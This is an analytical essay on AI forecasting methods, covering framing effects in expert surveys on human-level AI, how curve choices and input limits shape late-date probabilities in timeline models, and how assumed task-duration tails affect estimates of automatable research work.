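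The choice of curve affects the latest dates most. With gamma curves and averaged probabilities, the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) does not reach 80% until 2843. But among respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 90% chance was 100 years, or 2123.

Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He chose it partly for convenience. Taking the median year for each probability gives the same combined curve as taking the median probability for each year, so the analyst does not have to choose between them. The median also limits the influence of the fitted curve. If everyone had answered in the fixed-probabilities framing and every curve passed through its three points, the median forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90% would be the median answers, whichever family of curves was fitted.

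### How the wording moves the dates

The wording of the question affects the dates much more than the choice of curve does. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities for set years (the fixed-years framing) put it 34 years away. Chance differences between the groups cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, because Grace and colleagues assigned the framings at random to hundreds of people, and the fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

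The framing affects narrower milestones too. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years (2047 against 2116). If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes part of the gap to full automation of labour (FAOL) requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones.

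Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead a person to give a later date.

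The team's third way of estimating a date was to ask researchers how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it, and to project that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

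Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that both groups counted equally. He did this partly because of how people used the survey. He checked 20 articles that cited it and found that seven reported a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
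|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for FAOL comes from Adamczewski's recalculation and differs slightly from the published 2116. Since the curves have so little effect, nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from the pooling and the median. The pooled forecast has a later 20% date than HLMI alone and an earlier 80% date than either milestone alone, because taking a median tends to narrow the range.

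A critic could say that the 2073 date doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked. If one of the wordings misled respondents, pooling mixes good answers with bad ones. Adamczewski conceded that a purist might call expert opinion unstable under such large framing effects, but noted that the earlier analysts had already pooled fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers without objection. He advised against quoting the 50% date alone and would give the 20% and 80% dates and the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

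That disagreement also limits how much a better curve can improve the forecasts. The curve can reproduce what each respondent wrote, but the same person might have written something quite different under the other framing. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a defence of the survey's methods, lists inconsistent answers across framings as one of the survey's main weaknesses and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

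### Later surveys

The next edition collected its answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. The 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The gap had narrowed to 56 years, but the team still could not explain it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from.

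Adamczewski reported that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later editions of the survey. The code lets the analyst choose between the average and the median, and switching between them would affect comparisons across editions. In the 2023 answers, the median respondent's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was later than the date from the averaged curves, by three years among respondents who gave years (20 years against 17) and by six among those given fixed years (40 against 34). Switching to the median would therefore have made the date later, so it could not explain a shift from 2047 to 2042.

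The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). In April and May 2026, panelists estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, separately, the year it would arrive if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would and, assuming it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

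Asking in two steps lets respondents who doubt AGI will ever come say so without writing an infinite number of years. It also means that the chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying the medians puts it at about 40%, and a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers puts the 50% date near 2057. Both figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year.

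The institute's definition of AGI also differs from HLMI. It requires outperforming strong professionals only at non-physical work, so AGI should be easier to reach, yet the panel's dates are later than the 2024 survey's 2042. The institute also asks when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, which could be after AGI arrives.

A critic found an error in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, that no choice of curve could have fixed. The institute had asked what share of panel members would later say that AI matched a "rapid progress" scenario, but it reported the answer as a plain probability. It has since corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say so.

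Other researchers skip fitted curves when every participant answers in the same form. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reproduces economic growth forecasts that the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues collected from 69 economists and several other groups. The team took the median of the participants' 10th percentiles, then did the same for the 50th and 90th. This works for the percentiles that participants supplied, but it gives no probabilities between or beyond them.

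A poll can also have respondents choose from bands of years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, describes one that Cybernews ran among 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore falls in the three-to-five-year band, far earlier than in the other surveys. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Bands also hide each researcher's uncertainty, because someone who is sure AGI will take four years and someone who thinks it could take four or forty may tick the same box.

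## How much probability should fall on late dates?

The averaged gamma curves from the 2023 survey don't give full automation of labour an 80% chance until 2843, a year produced by the curves rather than given by any respondent. Simulated forecasts are also weakest at late dates. Two forecasters can both expect a milestone around 2030 and still disagree by decades about when it becomes nearly certain, partly because only one of them put upper limits on the input distributions.

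### A model with limits on its inputs

Thomas Kwa wrote the eight-parameter model for METR in about 15 hours. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The core is an equation for software efficiency S, whose yearly increase is

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra staff and extra computing power help, and a higher β means that further improvements are harder to find. AI does a share f of the tasks, and people do only the rest. Because human work limits the pace, L is divided by 1 − f, which doubles the effective staff when AI does half the tasks and multiplies it by 100 when AI does 99%. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f follows an S-shaped logistic curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, so Kwa uses 99% as the milestone.

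Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses". Five of them are ranges:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% | 50% |
| Slowness of automation | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 | 1 |
| Combined returns to staff and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 | 1 |
| Staff's part of those returns | 12% | 35% |

Slowness measures how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. A slowness of 1.5 means 4.5-fold growth, and 4.2 means 67-fold growth. The other inputs each have a single value. Software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026, staff doubles every year until 2029, and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

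Kwa draws a value from each range independently, using triangular distributions, so no run can go outside those ranges. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions, such as ruling out superexponential growth and complete automation. These make the date later in every run but do not widen the spread of dates.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only slowness and β move the date much. Setting β at 0.9 gives a median of 2034. Slowness must exceed 3.6, close to its upper limit, to move the median to 2036. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 needs both slow automation and steep diminishing returns. If each triangular distribution peaks in the middle of its range, about one run in ten draws a slowness above 3.6 and one in 25 draws a β above 0.9. Since the draws are independent, only about one run in 250 draws both.

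The limits also mean that no run can reach 99% automation later than about 2047, the date that comes from stepping the equation forward with all five ranges at their slowest ends.

A member of the AI Futures Project found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that a considered view should be more uncertain, but defended some of the confidence. If AI did at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is rising steeply, which counts against forecasts as late as 2049. If the automated share kept following a logistic curve at that pace, it would reach 99% around the end of 2031. The critic replied that nobody has good evidence about how much AI speeds up research now, or about whether the automated share follows a logistic curve.

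Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress hits a wall. A wall would mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, no new architectures appear, and companies find nothing new worth spending on. The simulation includes only a mild form of the first. Its low probability for late dates therefore assumes no wall, and a reader who thinks a wall is possible would need to add probability to those dates separately.

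### The same model with and without limits

The AI Futures Project's simplified uplift model is small enough to isolate the effect of the limits. The wait for an Automated Coder is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (P − 1)),

where P and A are the speed-ups of software engineers now and at the milestone, and d is the doubling time of the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 20 and 5 months gave May 2028. Suppose, purely for illustration, that d, P − 1 and A − 1 could each be half or double its median. The modeller can treat "half" and "double" as the limits of a triangular distribution or as the 80% interval of a lognormal. The middle row below is a lognormal narrowed to match the triangle's own 80% interval, which runs from 0.66 to 1.55 times the median.

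| Distribution of each input | Median date | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, half and double as limits | May 2028 | mid-2029 | spring 2030 |
| Lognormal with the triangle's 80% interval | May 2028 | mid-2029 | autumn 2030 |
| Lognormal, half and double as the 80% interval | May 2028 | spring 2030 | mid-2033 |

The median is the same in every row. Removing the limits while keeping the 80% interval changes nothing up to the 90th percentile and adds about half a year at the 99th. What the expert meant by "half" and "double" makes a larger difference. If the expert meant a 10% chance of a result worse than the stated value, treating that value as a limit moves the 90th percentile about ten months earlier. The triangular version also gives no probability to dates after late 2031.

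Most of the probability on late dates comes from the doubling time, d. If d is twice as long, the wait is twice as long, whereas halving P − 1 adds one doubling, or five months.

With ranges this narrow, an input distribution with no upper limit does little harm. Lopsided ranges cause more trouble, because a triangular distribution often can't represent them. Its median lies at least 29% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. With limits of 1 and 48 months, the median can't be lower than 14.8 months, so no triangle with those limits can match Lifland's median of 6.9 months for the cost-and-speed step. A modeller who still uses a triangle has to raise the median or lower the maximum, and lowering the maximum removes late dates.

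### Ten years or seventy

Lifland's forecasts used lognormal inputs with no upper limits, and the late ends of their date ranges have moved a great deal. The rows up to May 2025 are for a superhuman coder, and the later rows are for the somewhat weaker Automated Coder.

| Published | Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time-horizon extension | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
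| April 2025 | Benchmarks and gaps | December 2025 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's overall view | 2026 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| May 2025 | Time-horizon extension, revised | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| May 2025 | Benchmarks and gaps, revised | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | not stated | late 2030 | 2062 |
| December 2025 | Lifland's overall view | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
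| August 2026 | Lifland's overall view | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The May 2025 revision by Lifland and Jurkovic's lead forecaster moved the median of time-horizon extension by 18 months and its 90th percentile by 13 years. The revision mostly changed the equations, and the inputs were lognormal before and after. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's overall median moved earlier by two and a half years and the 90th percentile by about 15 years.

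Late percentiles move so far partly because progress in the models slows with time. In the April 2025 gaps model, growth in both computing power and research staff halves around 2028 or 2029, so a month of progress at the 2024 pace then takes roughly two calendar months. With the model's correlation, Lifland's six lognormal gaps need 30 months of progress in the median run and 150 at the 90th percentile. If the count starts in January 2026 and AI gives no help with research, the median run ends in mid-2028, before the slowdown matters. The 90th-percentile run would end in mid-2038 at a constant pace, but the slowdown delays it by almost ten years, to about 2048.

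In an answer to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave the same two causes for the long right tail, "the structure of the distribution" and slower growth in computing power and staff in later years. It also said that evidence for later dates might leave the forecasters less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Adjusting the result by hand

None of these forecasters treats the simulation's output as final. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Lifland gave the AI Futures Project's readers two main reasons. The model might have undiscovered mistakes or limitations, and shortages of training data might slow AI more than the model predicts, since it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

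The first reason was experience with the AI 2027 model. Its median for a superhuman coder had been December 2028, but Lifland had published 2030 to allow for unknown errors. By December 2025 the later date looked better, and the coding error in the research speed-up, which had made the old median nine months too early, was the kind of mistake Lifland had feared. Lifland made a smaller correction to the new model because the team had tested it more thoroughly.

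Kokotajlo widened the December forecast in both directions without changing the median. The chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050 became 6%, and the chance of very rapid change before the end of 2026 became 9%. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was instead slightly more confident than the model, because the three ways of estimating the Automated Coder date had agreed.

With Brendan Halstead's inputs that month, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One reason was that AI systems' judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck. Another was that Halstead expected unknown errors to move the median later. Some considerations pointed the other way, including early results suggesting that AI already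 matches human experts at choosing research directions.

Cutting 90% to 80% doubles the probability after January 2035, from 10% to 20%. A simple mixture would give a similar result. Suppose the model is right with probability w, and otherwise something outside it blocks the milestone until after 2035. Then 70% × w = 60% gives w = 0.86, and 90% × w = 80% gives w = 0.89. Halstead's hand adjustment therefore amounts to roughly a one-in-eight chance of such a block. The same allowance applied to Kwa's model would put about 12% after 2040, even if every run reached the milestone before then.

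We can use the percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 to check where the late tails come from. A lognormal is symmetric in ratios, so if the waiting time from mid-August 2026 were lognormal, its 90th percentile would be the median squared divided by the 10th percentile.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th percentile of a matching lognormal |
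|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | spring 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | about 2040 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 2040 |

Kokotajlo's dates fit a lognormal almost exactly, but Halstead's late end is ten years later than a lognormal would give, and Lifland's is thirty years later. The lognormal therefore explains only part of the length of their tails. The rest comes from the slowdown built into the model and from judgement.

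### Does anyone believe the tail?

Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from 1 month to 1,200 years. The lognormal through those numbers puts the 99th percentile at about 60,000 years, an absurd value that nobody intended. It barely changes the forecast, however, which depends on the number of doublings. Going from the median of 10 years to 60,000 years takes about 12.5 doublings. That is under five years if growth is exponential at 4.5 months per doubling, and almost no time if growth is superexponential.

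Lifland did state a belief about the tail for a closely related quantity, the horizon needed on real work instead of on METR's test tasks. The interval was 1 week to 12 years, and Lifland wanted "an even fatter right tail than a lognormal" but kept the lognormal, expecting growth to be strongly superexponential once horizons reached years.

Forecasters' hand adjustments are a better guide to their beliefs than their model inputs, because they make the adjustments after seeing a date. Lifland's have mostly lengthened the tail. In April 2025 the time-horizon model's 80% interval ended in 2039, while the interval for Lifland's overall view ended after 2050. That endpoint was first published as 2050 and changed to "after 2050" four days later. Jurkovic's two models gave 90th percentiles of 2033 and 2044, and Jurkovic settled on 2040. So forecasters with lognormal inputs have mostly not found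 the resulting 90th percentile too late. There is less evidence of what they believe about dates past the 90th percentile. Kokotajlo's 6% for no artificial general intelligence by 2050 is one stated belief about that region. Where forecasters state none, the probability depends only on the shape of the assumed distribution.

Nearly all the reasons for the adjustments concern factors the model leaves out, which are hard to represent by widening an input. A wider distribution for the doubling time gives more probability to late dates but also to very fast progress, as Johnson complained in 2025, whereas a data bottleneck would only delay the milestone. Halstead more directly adjusted the next stage, the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The model ignores AI's effect on chip design and production, which Halstead thought would make a stage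 of more than five years quite unlikely. Halstead therefore capped the stage's length in each run at two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal chances. The cap is crude, but it replaces the model's own tail with a stated belief.

The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which limits how far any of these tails can be trusted. METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019, so in December 2025 the rule extended the trend to about 2032, the same year as Lifland's median. The team runs its simulation into the 2050s and later, but warns that the model is more likely to diverge from reality the further it extrapolates. Roughly half of the probability in Lifland's forecast therefore fell after the period in which the team's own rule supports relying on the trend.

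Halstead gives 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050, so each percentage point between them takes a year and a half on average. A change of opinion too small to notice can therefore move the 90th percentile by several years, which makes its exact year nearly meaningless. The chance that the milestone comes after a fixed date, such as 2040, changes much less and is easier to argue about.

The surprise in November 2026 was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which pointed to earlier dates. Lifland, who had twice pushed forecasts later to allow for unknown errors, moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted by thezvi. If the new date holds, the AI 2027 model's unadjusted median of December 2028 will probably be more accurate than Lifland's 2030. Unknown errors can make a forecast too early or too late, and Kokotajlo's widening of the distribution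 on both sides in December 2025 allowed for that better than a correction towards later dates.

There are still reasons to keep some probability on late dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration METR measured, so his finding and METR's could both be true. If they are, the leading company's speed is weaker evidence of how soon AI will handle messy work elsewhere.

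The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Before August 2026, team members made different assumptions about this, so the 90th percentiles from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. None of the input distributions includes a deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects governments or companies to intervene has to add that delay. thezvi concludes that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is not a good plan.

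## How does the assumed spread of task durations change estimates of what AI can automate?

Forecasters estimate milestone dates by predicting when AI's time horizon will reach a target length. The horizon also helps estimate how much of a body of work AI can already do, but that requires a second distribution, of how the work divides between short and long tasks. Records of long tasks are scarce, so modellers have to assume the long end of this distribution too.

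### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people before they tested any AI. They collected 169 software and research tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours, and recruited professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt them. They had human timings for 148 of the tasks, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21. A timed task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half.

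Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The average steepness in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute ones.

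The formula depends only on the ratio t/h, so it compares durations on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 minute to 2 is as large a step as going from 8 hours to 16. On a linear scale, most of the tasks would cluster near zero. People's times on the same task also tend to differ by multiples, as lognormal quantities do. Kwa and colleagues found that average success falls in roughly a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises.

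In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from the data instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty barely rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

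Timed attempts are rarest among long tasks, where they matter most. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have timed human results. In March, METR (2026) examined how wrong such figures can be, assuming lognormal errors. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest durations in a noisy list are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

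Errors in the assumed task durations affect estimates of the time horizon more than estimates of how fast it grows. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that a systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

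With METR's new task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes these shifts to the new tasks probably having a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### From a horizon to a share of work

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the horizon to study whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. The paper calls such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It requires AI to take over research tasks (capability) and become cheaper to run (efficiency), both quickly enough.

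Nobody observes the share of research that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers it from two assumptions. An AI system completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto tail. If k is the tail index, the share of work left to people is

(share of work in tasks longer than 4 hours) × (h/4)^(−k)

Each doubling of the horizon h automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining work, however long the horizon already is. The estimate of k is 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87.

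| Tail index | Share of remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings to automate 99% of the work in tasks longer than 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 12.8 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 5.1 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.6 |

At 131 days per doubling, the two ends of the range are more than three years apart.

The estimate starts from the 96 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that people completed under timed conditions and that take at least a minute. Tadepalli calculates the index from only the 15 tasks longer than four hours. The method is to divide each task's length by four hours, take the logarithm, and average the results, giving longer tasks more weight. The index is the reciprocal of that average, so an average of 0.76 gives an index of 1.31.

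A true Pareto tail would have about the same index from any starting point inside the tail. Here the index rises from 0.52 when the tail starts at one hour to 0.73 at two hours and 1.31 at four, so the tail gets thinner at longer durations. The sample probably causes some of this, because it leaves out every task that nobody finished under timed conditions, including 26 of the 31 that METR puts at eight hours or more. Its longest measured task took 18.5 hours. Removing long tasks makes a tail look thinner, so the index for the full suite is probably below 1.31.

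The top of the range, 1.87, has a similar problem. It comes from 246 issues that open-source developers worked on in an earlier METR study, which had asked them for issues expected to take at most two hours.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

A tail index can describe how many tasks are long or how much of the work lies in long tasks, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a job consists of nine one-hour tasks and one nine-hour task. An AI system with a one-hour horizon can do 90% of the tasks but only half of the hours of work.

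Tadepalli's appendix shows that the 1.31 is an index of hours, in which each task counts in proportion to its length. The model needs this version because it treats research as a quantity of labour, and a ten-hour task takes ten times as much of a researcher's time as a one-hour task.

For an exact Pareto tail, the index of hours is one less than the index of tasks, because weighting each task by its length multiplies the curve by one power of the length. The same 15 tasks give a task index of 1.74, so the hours index would be 0.74, meaning that each doubling automates 40% of the remaining work. Using the task index in the formula by mistake would give 70%. The direct estimate from hours, 1.31, lies between the two indices, which is another sign that the 15 tasks do not follow a clean Pareto.

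The distinction matters more for GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Its published figures allow only a count index, which is 1.34. Tadepalli warns that this is not directly comparable with 1.31, although the values are close. Converting it to hours gives 0.34, which means each doubling automates only 21% of the remaining work.

### A Pareto tail or a lognormal one

Under a lognormal distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates a larger share of the remaining work than the last, because the tail thins out faster and faster. The starting share depends on the spread. The table compares Tadepalli's Pareto with two lognormals that each partly fit the 96 tasks. The narrow one matches the share of hours in tasks longer than 4 hours (74%) and 8 hours (37%). The wide one matches the median task length (0.4 hours) and the 90th percentile (5.5 hours).

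| Horizon grows from | Pareto, index 1.31 | Narrow lognormal | Wide lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 hours | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 60% | 74% | 17% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 60% | 88% | 23% |
| 32 to 64 hours | 60% | 95% | 28% |
| **Work beyond 4 hours still left to people at 64 hours** | **2.6%** | **0.08%** | **40%** |

In every row, the two lognormals differ more from each other than the narrow one does from the Pareto, even though both lognormals describe the same tasks. The narrow one assumes the sample is representative, so it implies that very long tasks hardly exist. The wide one expects about three of the 96 tasks to take longer than 18.5 hours. The sample has no tasks that long, but it excludes most of the tasks that METR thinks take that long. Timing people on the 26 missing tasks would help more in choosing between these columns than any test of fit on the 15.

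The choice of distribution family has less effect on the paper's central question. The paper defines an explosion by progress in the very long run, and under any lognormal the share of remaining tasks automated per doubling eventually approaches 100%. The capability condition is therefore always met eventually, and only efficiency can prevent an explosion.

### Why the baseline is 3.45 and the median 2.01

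Tadepalli measures capability by its returns, which have to exceed 1 for an explosion:

capability returns = (k × s × g) / ((1 − σ) × r)

The growth rate of the time horizon, g, is 1.93 a year, which corresponds to a doubling every 131 days. The software share, s, is the part of that growth that comes from better algorithms instead of more computing power. The growth rate of research staff is r. The elasticity σ describes how easily work on one research task can make up for a shortage of work on another. At zero, it cannot do so at all, and research moves only as fast as its slowest task. Baseline values are 1.31 for k, 0.46 for s, 0.61 for σ and 0.86 for r, so the returns are

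(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.47

The paper gives 3.45, and the difference is due to rounding. In the simulation, however, the median is only 2.01. The simulation draws k evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.52 and 1.87 (median 0.99) and σ evenly between 0 and 0.83 (median 0.415). Nearly three-quarters of the draws for each parameter fall below its baseline.

| Change | Capability returns |
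|---|---|
| All inputs at their baselines | 3.47 |
| Tail index from 1.31 to its median, 0.99 | 2.61 |
| Elasticity from 0.61 to its median, 0.415 | 1.74 |
| Software share from 0.46 to its median, 0.51 | 1.93 |
| Full simulation | 2.01 |

The medians of g and r equal their baselines, so g and r change nothing. The last small rise in the median comes from dividing by 1 − σ, because a high draw of σ can multiply the returns nearly sixfold, while a low draw at worst leaves them unchanged.

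If k, σ and s were instead drawn from triangular distributions over the same ranges, each peaking at its baseline, the median would be about 2.7. The paper's three-number summaries therefore allow a central estimate anywhere from 2 to nearly 3.5, depending on whether the baselines set the peaks of the distributions, are used directly to calculate the estimate, or are ignored in the sampling.

### What the 49% measures

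At baseline, efficiency returns (the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff) are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, capability returns exceeded 1 in 85%, and both did in 49%.

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, using distributions chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an explosion, and that the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model were right. The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion, and AI that picks research directions better than any person, which could help cause one.

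Changing the assumed tail of task durations can raise the 49% estimate to at most 56%, because the efficiency condition holds in only 56% of draws. Fixing the tail index at 1.31 raises the estimate to about 55%, because capability returns then stay above 1 in nearly every draw, even when tasks cannot substitute for each other. Fixing the index at 0.52 lowers the estimate to about 31%. Replacing the Pareto distribution with a lognormal gives 56%.

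The choice of distribution family can make little difference to a yes-or-no result, such as whether efficiency returns exceed 1. For the efficiency input, Tadepalli averaged four published growth rates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09), giving half the weight to the first, and put a single lognormal around the average. That curve almost never produces a value near 0.09, although that estimate has a sixth of the weight. Drawing from the four sources separately, in proportion to their weights, would include such values, but would only raise the share of draws in which efficiency returns exceed 1 from 56% to about 57%.

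### Ranking the inputs

To find which input matters most, Tadepalli calculated first-order Sobol indices. An input's index is the fraction of the variance in the outcome that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's exact value while the others stayed uncertain. The outcome is 1 for each draw in which an explosion occurs and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25.

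| Input | Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.45 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.11 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0.00 |

The indices add up to 0.61. The other 39% of the variance comes from interactions between inputs, such as slow efficiency growth that matters only when staff also grow quickly. Learning the values of all five inputs other than efficiency growth would together remove 24% of the variance.

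Efficiency growth has a sensitivity index of 0.45 because the outcome changes almost completely across its range. No draw in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth leads to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Varying the tail index moves the share of draws that lead to an explosion only from 31% to 56%, and the share is close to 56% over much of the range. Variance depends on squared differences, so the sensitivity index for the tail index is very small.

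An input's Sobol index depends on the distribution that the modeller gave it. Narrowing the distribution lowers the index, and fixing the input at one value makes it zero. Tadepalli's Sobol index of 0.02 therefore depends on the assumption that the tail index lies between 0.52 and 1.87. Extending that range down to 0.34, the GDPval figure after conversion to hours, would roughly triple the Sobol index to 0.07 and lower the 49% to about 43%. Efficiency growth would still rank first by a wide margin. The ranking also leaves out inputs that the model lacks, such as experimental computing power.

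### The horizon depends on the tasks

These estimates all use a single horizon, measured on METR's task suite. In 2025 METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning problems, although they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

The 50% horizon also varies between kinds of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, the horizon is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The author had previously expected a factor of 4 and thinks that well over 100 is plausible. On such tasks an AI system can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes them, so a single mistake seldom ruins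 the attempt. In the author's trials on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, AI systems completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of the work. The factor of 20 is the author's judgement from trials and demonstrations like these and, unlike METR's figures, is not based on timed human attempts.

For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the same author thinks the horizon is a half or a third as long as on METR's suite. The horizon on easily checked tasks is then 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work, a gap of between five and six doublings. With a tail index of 1.31, that many doublings would take AI from automating none of the work in long tasks to automating 99% of it.

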